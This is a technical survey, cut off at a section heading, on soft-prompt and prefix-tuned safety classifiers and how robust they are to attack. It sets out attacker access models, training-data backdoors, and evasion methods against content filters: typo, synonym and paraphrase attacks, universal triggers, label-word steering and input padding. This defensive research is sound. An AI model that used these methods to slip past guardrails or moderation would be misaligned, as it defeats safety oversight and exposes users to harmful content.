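# Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-Tuned and Prefix-Tuned Components in AI Safety Pipelines

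## How learned prompts and prefixes steer a frozen model

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that engineers place before a language model's input to change the model's behavior. The model's weights stay fixed, so one frozen model can serve many purposes, each with its own small set of vectors. Prefix tuning is similar but adds learned vectors at every layer instead of only at the input. Both methods date from 2021 and are forms of parameter-efficient tuning, which adapts a large model by training a small number of added parameters. Developers of safety systems can use them to turn a general model into a harmful-content classifier or to make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests. Adversarial robustness is how well such a component keeps working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail.

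A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model first looks up each input token in an embedding table, which holds one vector, or embedding, per token. In a model of width 4,096, each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer contains attention heads. An attention head computes a new vector for each position in the text as a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can see, with weights that add up to 1. The rest of the layer processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.

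The model's layers will process any vector of the right length, even if it doesn't come from the embedding table. The table has a finite number of rows (32,000 in LLaMA-7B), but the space of possible vectors is continuous. Soft prompts and some of the attacks on them depend on the model accepting vectors that are not in the table.

A typical safety pipeline has three stages. An input filter checks the user's message and can block it, the main model writes an answer, and an output filter checks that answer before the user sees it. Both filters are usually called guardrails. The message may include text from web pages or documents, so all three stages also process words the user did not write. A learned prompt can go in front of a frozen model that acts as one of the filters, or in front of the main model, where it is a safety prefix. One frozen model could in principle do all three jobs.

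### Training a prompt instead of a model

The simplest version is prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced at Google. Let E(x) be the embeddings of the input text x, and let P be a matrix with one row for each vector of the soft prompt. The model receives the two joined together, [P; E(x)]. Training looks for

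minimum over P of: − Σ log Pr( y | [P; E(x)] )

where the sum runs over labelled examples and y is the right answer to each. At every step the training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures how much probability the right answers received, and traces back through the frozen weights how a small change in each number of P would have raised that probability. It then changes P and nothing else. For a classifier, y is simply a label word. Lester and colleagues used 30,000 such steps with 32 examples in each.

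The resulting files are tiny. A prompt of five vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, has 20,480 parameters, compared with 11 billion in T5 XXL, the largest model tested. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, a soft prompt on T5 XXL matched the results of training all the model's weights. The default prompt had 100 vectors, though T5 XXL did well even with one. On smaller models, soft prompts did clearly worse than full training, and results depended more on the prompt's length and starting values. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) still lists unstable training and dependence on model size among the method's main problems.

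A trained soft prompt is hard to read. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary entries closest to each learned vector and found sensible clusters, such as several forms of the word "technology", but the vectors in order did not form an instruction. A safety team therefore has to test a soft prompt, because it cannot review one the way it would review a written system prompt.

Prefix tuning came slightly earlier, from Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*. To describe it one needs two more terms. An attention head holds a key and a value for each position: the key determines how much weight the position receives, and the value is what the position contributes to the average. Prefix tuning adds positions that correspond to no token at all and trains their keys and values directly, at every layer. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, a prefix of length 10 therefore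 has

10 positions × 24 layers × 2 (key and value) × 1,024 = 491,520 parameters,

which agrees with the rounded figure of 500,000 that Li and Liang give.

To test how much the extra layers help, they also trained vectors only at the input, as in prompt tuning. GPT-2's descriptions of restaurant data then fell from 69.7 to 62.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human-written text. Later results on T5 suggest that a large enough model closes much of this gap, at least on classification and question answering.

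In a model that processes text from left to right, any soft prompt can be converted into an equivalent prefix by storing the keys and values the model computes for it at each layer. Most prefixes, however, correspond to no soft prompt. Lester and colleagues point out that in an encoder such as T5's, where every position can see every other, the input can alter the prompt's representations in deeper layers, whereas the entries of a prefix are the same for every input. They count this as an advantage of prompt tuning. It could also be a security weakness, because an attacker's text can alter the representations of the defender's prompt, but their experiments did not include an attacker.

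Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a trained update to a model's weights. For a weight matrix W₀, *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps W₀ frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. The inner dimension of B and A, called the rank, can be as low as one or two. After training, the operator can add BA into W₀ and discard the separate matrices. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LoRA geometrically as moving the model to a new point in the space of possible weights, and a prefix as extending the network. Full fine-tuning can move every weight.

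The table compares the four methods on GPT-2 medium, which has about 345 million weights. The counts are calculated from the definitions, assuming rank 4 on two square matrices per layer for LoRA.

| Method | What training changes | Parameters | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning, length 10 | vectors at the input | 10,240 | 0.003% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | thin matrices added to weights | 393,216 | 0.11% |
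| Prefix tuning, length 10 | keys and values at every layer | 491,520 | 0.14% |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 345 million | 100% |

Learned prompts appeal for safety work because they are small, as LoRA files are, and because they are easy to serve. Li and Liang note that because the shared model remains intact, an operator can process requests with different prefixes in a single batch. This is awkward with LoRA once the operator has merged the matrices into the weights. A company that already runs a large chatbot could thus add a filter with only a few thousand more numbers and an extra pass through the model.

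### What a prefix does inside one attention head

The arithmetic of a single head is short, and it settles a good deal about what a learned prompt can and cannot do. For the current position, the head computes a score for every input token from that token's key. Write wⱼ for the exponential of the score of token j. Without a prefix, token j receives the share

aⱼ = wⱼ / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

and the head's output is the average o = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where vⱼ is the value of token j.

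Now add a prefix of one vector, with its own number w₀ and value v₀. The numbers w₁ to wₙ do not change, because they depend only on the input tokens and the frozen weights. Only the total in the denominator grows. Let λ = w₀ / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ) be the share that goes to the prefix. Then

a′ⱼ = (1 − λ) aⱼ  and  o′ = λv₀ + (1 − λ)o.

The head's new output is a mixture of the prefix's contribution and the output the head would have produced without it. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this form for prefixes of any length, with a weighted average of the prefix's values replacing v₀. Every input token's share of attention shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two shares does not change.

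If two input tokens have unnormalized attention weights w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 1, their shares of the attention are 0.8 and 0.2. Adding a prefix vector with w₀ = 5 raises the total weight to 10, so the prefix gets half the attention and the tokens' shares fall to 0.4 and 0.1. The first token still gets four times the attention of the second. If the tokens have the values 10 and 0 in one coordinate and the prefix has the value 2, the head's output in that coordinate moves from 8 to 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 5. No choice of prefix could make this head, in this layer, put more weight on the second token than on the first.

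In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi described a limit that follows from this. A prefix of one vector can only push the head's output towards a fixed direction. The input affects the strength of the push, through λ, but not its direction. Longer prefixes allow a choice among more directions, but in the cases they examined, attention was distributed over the prefix in nearly the same way whatever the input, so the trained prefixes made little use of that choice. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, because it can change how the head computes the scores.

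They showed the consequence with a toy transformer of one layer and one head, trained to sort ten digits into ascending order. It got 91% of sequences exactly right. On descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a prefix of length one reached 0%. The pretrained head attended first to the small digits, and no prefix could make it attend first to the large ones. A second toy model was pretrained on four tasks (sort up, sort down, add one, add two) with nothing to indicate which one applied. A prefix could select any of the four, with accuracies between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model, a prefix could also combine two skills learned in pretraining, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a counting task that required a new skill.

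A prefix therefore mainly selects among things the model can already do. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) reach a related conclusion by treating a prompt as evidence on which a pretrained predictor conditions. They find that some limits of prompting can be overcome only by tuning the weights.

A learned prompt can turn a frozen model into a good content filter only if the model already represents the difference between harmful and harmless text, as large models plausibly do. The prompt also removes none of the model's existing skills. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts cannot create new adversarial behaviour, so the success of adversarial prompts against aligned chatbots suggests that alignment training masked the unwanted skills rather than removing them. This reasoning applies even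 more strongly to a safety prefix, because it leaves every weight unchanged. The attacker's text and the defender's prefix both act as context that influences how the model uses the same skills.

### Why deeper layers complicate the limit

The result about fixed ratios holds within one layer, for given inputs to that layer. In the first layer, those inputs are the embeddings of the text. From the second layer on, they are outputs of earlier layers, which the prefix has already shifted. Petrov and colleagues work this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. The score between two tokens in the second layer then has four parts: one from the prefix alone, one that depends on the first token, one that depends on the second, and the original score, scaled down. A token aligned with the direction of the prefix's shift can therefore gain attention relative to its neighbours. In this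 simplified setting, the prefix still cannot add a new term that depends on both tokens jointly. Real models have dozens of layers with further processing between them, so the algebra soon stops being informative.

Researchers disagree about how much of the limit remains in large models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in deep language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. The prefixes still performed badly, with ordinary prefix tuning's reported average across six few-shot settings about 21 percentage points below LoRA's. They conclude that rigid attention cannot explain the poor performance. Petrov and colleagues have one comparison that points the other way. In a four-layer model, a LoRA update reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters stayed at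 0%. But a four-layer model is very small, and they acknowledge that the extension to large pretrained models is unproven. The single-layer result is an uncontested theorem, but it is weak evidence about how a modern chatbot would behave.

Some theoretical results seem to prove the opposite, but only for transformers built for the purpose. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that, given the right soft prompt, can approximate any sufficiently smooth function from sequences to sequences to any desired accuracy. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025) reviews a later proof that needs only one attention head, and cautions that training may not find the right prefix. The main weakness of these proofs is that they rely on particular weights, as *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) observes,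 and nothing guarantees that ordinary training produces anything like them. They therefore don't show what a prompt can make T5 or LLaMA do.

Wang and colleagues favor the mixture itself as the explanation for poor results on ordinary tasks. λ is a share of a fixed total, so more attention to the input leaves less for the prefix. If every position had the same score, a prefix of ten vectors would hold half of the attention over an input of ten tokens, and 1% of it over an input of 990. Real scores are far from equal, and training can raise those of the prefix, so these numbers only illustrate how a longer input can reduce the prefix's share. This is a concern for a safety component because the attacker often controls the input's length. Wang and colleagues did not test whether padding a message weakens a safety prefix.

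Lester and colleagues also trained models on questions about Wikipedia text and tested them on other kinds of text. On school textbooks, prompt tuning scored 66.8 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and full fine-tuning scored 54.3. They suggest that a frozen model has less opportunity to memorise quirks of the training set. They reasonably call this robustness, but it doesn't show that prompt tuning resists attack, because the textbooks were not designed to fool the model. An adversary searches for inputs on which the component fails, and good average performance on unfamiliar text doesn't limit how badly the component can do on those inputs.

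### What an attacker may reach

Robustness claims mean little without a description of the attacker's access. For learned prompts, an attacker may have one or more of five kinds of access.

- The text only. This is the position of anyone who types into a chatbot, and of anyone who plants instructions in a web page that the model will later process, which is prompt injection. Such an attacker sees the replies, or perhaps only whether a filter blocked the message.
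- The frozen model's weights. Many base models are public; Lester and colleagues released the adapted T5 models from their experiments. An attacker who downloads the base model can compute gradients through it without ever seeing the soft prompt that a particular company uses.
- The soft prompt's values. At four bytes per number, 20,480 parameters occupy about 80 kilobytes, so a leak is no harder than emailing a photograph. The owner may also have published the file.
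- The vector input channel. Some systems might accept embeddings or stored prefixes directly in place of text. Petrov and colleagues mention calls for commercial model services to offer exactly this.
- The training data. An attacker who can slip examples into the labelled set acts before the soft prompt exists, and may leave a backdoor in it, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

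Unlike text access and bad training data, which threaten every text classifier, the vector channel lets an attacker choose any point in the embedding space. Someone who must write text can only choose among the rows of the embedding table. Petrov and colleagues give a rough idea of the gap. They got 24,426 distinct completions from LLaMA-7B by using each of its 32,000 tokens in turn as the whole prompt, and found 46,812 distinct ten-token outputs by varying one free vector, in a search that was not exhaustive.

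Prompt tuning also typically pairs a public model with a small private prompt, much as LoRA pairs one with a small set of private weights. Outsiders then have the whole classifier except the prompt, whereas they would have at best an imperfect copy if the company had fine-tuned all the weights and kept them secret. Experiments are needed to show whether keeping the prompt's 20,480 numbers secret protects the classifier.

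### Kinds of attack and how to measure them

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, which for a prompt-tuned component means having both the frozen model and the soft prompt. The gradients show which changes to the input will move the output fastest. A transfer attack requires less access. The attacker builds it on one model, such as the public base model with their own soft prompt, and then uses it on the real component, hoping that it fails on the same inputs. An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. It depends more on knowledge and effort than on access, so it can be white-box or consist only of text.

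Researchers mostly report the outcome using attack success rate and robust accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered them.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not always add up to 100%. Suppose a filter catches 900 of 1,000 harmful messages, but only 600 after an attacker rewords them all. Robust accuracy on these messages is 60%. The attack success rate is 40% if it counts every reworded message that got through. But the filter had already missed 100 messages before the rewording. If those 100 are among the 400 it now misses, the attack defeated the filter on 300 of the 900 messages it used to catch, or 33%. Papers differ in which denominator they use, and this alone can make comparisons between them misleading.

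Neither number means much without the error rate on harmless messages, since a filter that blocks everything has perfect robust accuracy on harmful ones. The number of tries also matters. Even an attack that works only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries.

Measured robust accuracy also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searched. An input is strictly robust only if no permitted alteration changes the classifier's answer. Testers cannot check every rewording of a sentence, so they report how many inputs survived the attacks they ran. The published figure is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could lower it.

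## How a prompt-tuned safety classifier is built

Companies usually build a moderation classifier by collecting thousands or millions of labelled comments and training one model for all their customers. But forums have different rules and revise them when new topics such as COVID-19 come up. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) proposed a cheaper method, based on soft prompts, for building what they call agile classifiers. They wanted a small organisation to be able to write its own policy, train a classifier for it and revise the result within a day. Their paper describes each step in enough detail to show where an attacker might interfere.

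### From a policy to a score

Building a classifier starts with a policy that can be stated as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a comment is hostile. Mozes and colleagues tried 15 labelling schemes: five for offensive messages in conversations, seven for unhealthy comments on a news site, and three for the quality of answers to controversial questions, such as whether an answer is neutral.

People then label examples. The team used training sets of 10 to 2,000 examples, half of them violations. Eighty examples were already too many to fit in the input of the models they used. They were also too few for ordinary fine-tuning, because a large model tends to memorise a small training set when all its weights can change.

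The training follows Lester and colleagues. For most tasks the soft prompt had ten vectors, which makes 40,960 trainable numbers on T5 XXL and 81,920 on PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters. Each vector starts as a copy of the embedding of a randomly chosen common vocabulary entry. The training program goes through the examples 20 times, measures the error on up to 500 other labelled examples after each pass, and keeps the version with the lowest error.

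To classify a message x, the system runs the soft prompt and the message through the frozen model and looks at the scores the model gives to two possible next words, "yes" and "no". Call these scores z_yes and z_no. Then

score(x) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

With z_yes = 3 and z_no = 1, the score is 0.88. The operator picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

The formula leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose an unusual input leads the model to assign nearly all the probability to other words, so that "yes" has 0.2% and "no" has 0.1%. The score is still 0.67, the same as if the two words had 60% and 30%. To detect inputs that divert the model from its task, an operator would also have to record the total probability of the two words.

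### What 80 examples achieved

The table gives F1 scores for detecting offensive messages in three conversational datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that are flagged), and a perfect classifier scores 1. The BERT column shows results for an older, much smaller model whose weights were all trainable. The "written prompt" column shows results for PaLM with no further training, given at most 12 examples as ordinary text.

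| Test set | BERT, 24,000 examples | PaLM, written prompt | PaLM, soft prompt, 80 examples | PaLM, soft prompt, 2,000 | T5 XXL, soft prompt, 80 | T5 XXL, soft prompt, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Multi-turn | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

On the adversarial set, PaLM 62B with a soft prompt tuned on 80 examples scored ten points higher than a BERT model fully fine-tuned on 24,000. This isn't a clean comparison of the two training methods, because PaLM 62B has more than 500 times as many parameters as BERT and matched it on this set before prompt tuning. On the standard set, the soft prompt tuned on 80 examples scored slightly below both BERT and the written prompt.

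Performance depends heavily on the frozen model. With 80 examples, the T5 XXL classifiers were useless on all three datasets, which Mozes and colleagues attribute to a bias towards the more common class. With 2,000 examples, T5 XXL matched PaLM on the adversarial dataset but remained poor on longer conversations. It did much better at judging answers to controversial questions, where 80 examples were enough to match PaLM on two of the three labels. A team that can't run a very large model may therefore need only 80 examples for some tasks, but it can't assume that 80 will be enough.

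The figure of 80 also understates the labelling work. The 500 examples used to choose the best version need labels too. Because half of the training examples are violations, someone has to find 40. Only 2.6% of the news-site comments in the training data were hostile, so a labeller picking comments at random would have to read about 1,500 to find 40 hostile ones. A team can avoid this by writing its own examples, as an expert did for the 150 answers to controversial questions, but the filter then reflects one person's idea of what violations look like.

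### Why hard examples are not an adaptive attack

To build the second, "adversarial" test set, researchers asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that an existing classifier would label safe. These messages are harder to classify than ordinary insults, so a good score on them is useful, but despite the test set's name, it is not evidence that the soft-prompt classifier resists attack.

The set dates from 2019, two years before the first paper on prompt tuning. The crowdworkers who wrote it were trying to fool a different classifier and got feedback only from that one. An adaptive attacker sends messages to the classifier in use, drops the ones it catches and revises the ones that nearly get through. The training examples also came from the same collection as the test messages, so the soft prompt had already learned from the tricks it was tested on. If the classifier that the crowdworkers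 fooled resembled BERT, selecting messages that fooled it would also have made the set unusually hard for BERT, which would account for part of the ten-point gap.

*You Only Prompt Once* (He, Zannettou and colleagues, 2023) has a similar problem in a small test of soft prompts trained to detect toxic posts with smaller T5 and GPT-2 models. When the researchers repeated letters or inserted spaces in the toxic words of 100 posts, accuracy fell from 98% to 97%, and they concluded that prompt tuning is robust to adversarial perturbation. But they did not search for changes that fooled the classifier, and the training data already contained posts with similar misspellings.

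### When a new rule comes with five examples

Sometimes a moderation team has far fewer than 80 examples. A new slur or kind of attack may show up in a handful of reports, and the team can't choose which ones. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They started with PaLM 62B, fine-tuned on several existing safety rules, and tried to add one more rule from five random examples.

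Their method searches the training data of the old rules for the 100 examples most similar to the five new ones, measuring similarity by shared words or by sentence embeddings. It then trains a soft prompt of about 50,000 parameters on all 105. They tested it on Wikipedia comments with five kinds of toxicity, leaving out one kind at a time. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment, so 0.5 is guessing. Averaged over the five kinds, the results were:

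| Method | Training examples for the new rule | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier, unchanged | none | 0.73 |
| Soft prompt | 5 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 5 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5, plus 100 similar ones | 0.82 |
| Soft prompt | 5, plus 100 similar ones | 0.90 |

The similarity of the added examples is essential. On a second task, moral judgements about everyday actions, adding 100 random old examples to the soft prompt's training set brought almost no improvement. Balashankar and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a soft prompt trained on only five examples depended heavily on which five were used. With the 100 similar examples added, even a badly chosen five worked about as well as any other.

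They take the last two rows of the table as evidence that tuning few parameters is better than tuning all of them when data is scarce. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to prefer soft prompts in particular. With five examples, LoRA did better than the soft prompt on nine of the ten rules across the two tasks, though often by less than the margin of error. They did not report results for LoRA with the 100 added examples, which a team choosing between the two methods would want.

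As they note, the five examples typically come from real users or from people hired to attack the system. An attacker could therefore supply some of them, and because the set is so small, each planted example has a large effect on the classifier.

### What the parts expose and protect

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) falls between a soft-prompt classifier and an ordinary one. The team, at Samsung, wanted a guardrail that fits on a phone. A separate guard model would double the memory needed, so they reused the frozen chat model. It generates replies as usual, but for a safety check the system switches on LoRA matrices and sends the result to a new output layer, or head, that gives a probability of harm. The design saves memory but not computation, because the check needs its own pass through the model.

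With Llama 2 7B as the chat model, LoRA-Guard added 4.2 million parameters, while Llama Guard, Meta's separate guard model, has 6.7 billion. On ToxicChat, which contains about 10,000 real exchanges with a chatbot, LoRA-Guard scored 0.91 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, compared with 0.81 for a fully fine-tuned Llama Guard. The scores are only roughly comparable, because Llama Guard's seems to cover user prompts alone, while LoRA-Guard was trained on prompts together with replies.

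| | Soft prompt on T5 XXL | LoRA-Guard on Llama 2 7B | Fully tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights shared with other uses | all 11 billion | all 7 billion | none |
| Trained numbers | 40,960 | 4.2 million | about 110 million |
| Source of the score | two label words | new output head | new output head |
| To change the policy | load another prompt | load other matrices and head | load another model |

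Sharing a frozen model gives attackers the most information when the model is public, as T5 XXL is. Google never released PaLM's weights, so an outsider attacking a filter built on PaLM would have had only text to work with. LoRA-Guard on a public Llama model is exposed in the same way as the T5 classifier, although more of it is secret. Sharing also means that a text the frozen model represents badly may both evade the filter and mislead the chatbot, since they use the same layers. Neither team tested for this. But sharing protects the chatbot's quality. Elesedy and colleagues point out that switching off the LoRA matrices restores the original chat model exactly, and removing a soft prompt does the same.

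Developers train the new head of an ordinary classifier from scratch, so an attacker who wants gradients needs a copy of that layer or a good imitation. A soft-prompt classifier uses the base model's existing output layer, which an attacker already has if the base model is public. Having no new layer to train may help when there are only 80 examples. With more data, the choice hardly affects accuracy. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 29,000 prompts and found little difference between a new head and a verdict word under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, though they did not test soft prompts.

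Label words create a more specific problem, because the score depends on which word the model expects next, and the user's message affects that. A message that makes "no" the natural next word can lower the score without being any less harmful. This is one way the text being judged can control a guard's verdict. Many fully tuned guards also use label words, since they answer by generating a verdict. A soft prompt can be used without label words. For example, *The Safety Reminder* (2025) describes a soft prompt for models that process images and text, trained together with a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last prompt vector.

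The prompt is a small file separate from the frozen model, so once attackers have learned to beat it, the defender can replace it without changing the model. Its size also makes it easier to steal or swap, because it takes up kilobytes, while a large, fully tuned guard takes up gigabytes. A prompt works only with the base model it was trained with. One made for T5 XXL, which takes vectors of 4,096 numbers, doesn't even fit PaLM 62B, which takes vectors of 8,192. An operator who upgrades the shared model therefore has to train and test every prompt again.

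### A weakness that all these designs share

Classifiers of all these kinds often miss harm that looks different from the examples in their training set. He, Zannettou and colleagues trained a soft prompt on one collection of hateful posts and tested it on another. It scored an F1 of 0.42, while a prompt trained on the second collection scored 0.84. LoRA-Guard showed a similar drop. On Llama 3 8B, a guard trained on 1,680 prompts from an OpenAI moderation dataset scored 0.39 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.90 for one trained on ToxicChat itself. However, a guard trained on ToxicChat did almost as well on the OpenAI data as one trained on that data. ToxicChat contains attempts to trick a chatbot, which may explain the difference.

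Alderete and colleagues found the same with LoRA and full fine-tuning. On prompts like those in the training data, every one of their 400-million-parameter classifiers beat an 8-billion-parameter model that was given instructions but no task-specific training. On synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training, the classifiers fell 8 to 23 percentage points behind the larger model. They also flagged between 27% and 66% of harmless prompts that merely looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%. The larger model's size may account for part of this. But learned continuous inputs can't be the cause of the failure, because it appears with LoRA and full fine-tuning as well as with soft prompts.

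### What developers use in practice

Google's own teaching material moved away from soft prompts within a year. *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024) refers readers to the paper by Mozes and colleagues for the method and keeps the scoring by label words, but it trains LoRA matrices of rank 4 on Gemma 2B, a small open model. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.80 with 200 examples of hateful and harmless comments, and 0.84 with 800. Google's guidance page *Agile Classifiers* also uses LoRA. The tutorial's stated reason is that LoRA and a small model run faster. The results for T5 XXL suggest a second reason, which is that soft prompts may need a much larger model to work well on some tasks. On offensive messages and unhealthy comments, soft prompts trained on 80 examples did well only on PaLM 62B, which is so large that few organisations would want to run it on every message.

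Developers of current guard models have mostly chosen full fine-tuning or LoRA. Alderete and colleagues describe the widely used open guards as models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 to 87,000 examples to generate a verdict, and they name two that use LoRA. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, object that generating text is a slow way to classify it. They instead use a model of 0.3 billion parameters with a classification head, which came within 1.7 F1 points of the best large guard at judging user prompts. Developers haven't returned to soft prompts for small datasets either. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, adapted three existing guards using a memory-saving form of LoRA, although his dataset of 779 conversations was small enough to suit an agile classifier.

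Recent guards still have the problem that agile classifiers were meant to solve. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) notes that Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and other recent guards need new data and retraining whenever the policy changes. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) assembled 56,653 training examples to cover finance, medicine and law.

Reports of soft prompts in working moderation systems do not describe prompt-tuned classifiers. The game company Ubisoft runs a chat filter that flags about 50 players per game per day. *Unified Game Moderation* (Yang, Tullo and Rabbany, 2025) calls the filter's method "soft-prompting". The filter adds a token for the game being played to each input, but the developers then fine-tune the entire model. In December 2025 Qualcomm showed soft prompts running on a phone, which Tindall's *Soft Prompts for On-Device Content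 Moderation* presents as a demonstration. Those prompts make the main model's own answers safer and do not act as a classifier. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) describes the approach as a way to avoid the memory use and delay of a separate guard model.

Commercial support for prompt tuning in general has also shrunk. In June 2025, IBM announced in *What's new for watsonx as a Service* that it had deprecated prompt tuning on its AI platform and would soon withdraw it. Research continues, including Ghorbanpour, Hangya and Fraser (2025), *Fine-Grained Transfer Learning for Harmful Content Detection through Label-Specific Soft Prompt Tuning*. But there seems to be no public record from 2025 or 2026 of a moderation service that runs on a soft prompt and a frozen model. Such services may exist, since companies rarely publish how they tune their filters,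 but the available evidence suggests they are rare. Most of what researchers know about attacks on prompt-tuned classifiers comes from laboratory versions.

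## Text attacks on prompt-tuned and prefix-tuned classifiers

Yang and Liu (2022) ran the most thorough of these laboratory tests in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*. They trained prefixes to classify film reviews, news stories and sentence pairs, then tested them against five published attacks. Each attack changes the wording of a text until the classifier gets it wrong, and is supposed to preserve the meaning. None of the tasks involved harmful content, but someone trying to get past a content filter would use the same kinds of attack.

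### What each attack may change

Character attacks replace letters with others that look similar. Human readers barely notice the change, but the altered word is usually missing from the model's vocabulary. The model then receives the word as several fragments, whose embeddings may have little to do with the original word. VIPER, the character attack used in these tests, needs no access to the classifier.

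Word substitution attacks replace words with synonyms. One such attack, PWWS, finds the words that most affect the classifier's score and replaces them one by one until the classification changes. It needs access to the score, so a filter that reveals only whether it blocked a message would be harder to attack this way.

In a paraphrase attack, a separate model rewrites the whole sentence with different grammar. SCPN, the version used here, does this without using the classifier. TextBugger combines word replacements with small typos and uses gradients to choose where they will most affect the classifier's output. Computing these gradients requires the frozen model's weights and the prefix. An attacker without the prefix could use gradients from the frozen model alone, but these may not be good enough.

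A universal trigger attack leaves the message intact and puts the same few words in front of every message. A program finds these words by using gradients to search the vocabulary for tokens that raise the classifier's average error over many messages. The search needs full access to the classifier and a lot of computation, but anyone can then paste the trigger into a message. Yang and Liu searched for a three-token trigger for each class. They ran the search on the test messages, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. They note that triggers have much in common with learned prompts. Both are short sequences, found using gradients, that come before the input and steer the model, though a trigger has to consist of real tokens.

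### How far accuracy fell

The frozen model was GPT-2 medium, with a prefix of length 10. The input was the text, a fixed question and a marker, and the model had to produce the right label word after it. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews. AG's News has stories on four topics. SNLI has pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For comparison, Yang and Liu also trained all of GPT-2's weights on SST-2. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

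| Classifier | Random guessing | Unaltered text | Word substitution | Character changes | Paraphrase | Words and characters | Universal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix, SST-2 | 50 | 92.48 | 16.64 | 1.92 | 31.58 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, SST-2 | 50 | 93.68 | 24.77 | 4.61 | 30.15 | 17.74 | 23.89 |
| Prefix, AG's News | 25 | 86.42 | 43.00 | 24.55 | 43.20 | 43.22 | 52.20 |
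| Prefix, SNLI | 33 | 72.48 | 25.51 | 29.69 | 42.46 | 32.88 | 30.20 |

On SST-2, all five attacks pushed accuracy well below the 50% expected from random guessing. An attack that only destroyed information would leave accuracy near that level. To push it lower, the attacker has to pick changes that turn right answers into wrong ones. The 1.92% accuracy under VIPER's character changes is therefore odd, because Yang and Liu describe VIPER as blind. Perhaps the attack software tried several spellings of each review and kept one that worked. Or perhaps the garbled text led GPT-2 to answer with a word that was neither label. In that case, an operator could have noticed by recording the total probability of the label words.

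The fully tuned model collapsed too, so most of the weakness is not specific to prefixes. The prefix did worse under four of the five attacks and slightly better under paraphrase. The gap is widest for triggers, at 5% against 24%. Triggers may hurt the prefix more because both steer the same frozen weights, whereas full fine-tuning builds the task into the weights. But the comparison uses a single dataset, and one trigger search may have found a stronger trigger than the other.

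All these figures are calculated as if the altered text still deserved its original label, which is not always true. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023), Raman, Maini and colleagues gave graduate students 250 examples from a yes-or-no reading test, about two thirds of which a word-substitution attack had altered. The students answered 85% of the untouched examples correctly but only 74% of the altered ones. They suspected tampering in 29% of the altered examples and 6% of the others. Some of the errors counted in tests like these are therefore probably texts whose meaning changed, so true robust accuracy is somewhat higher than the published figure.

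### Adversarial training of a prefix

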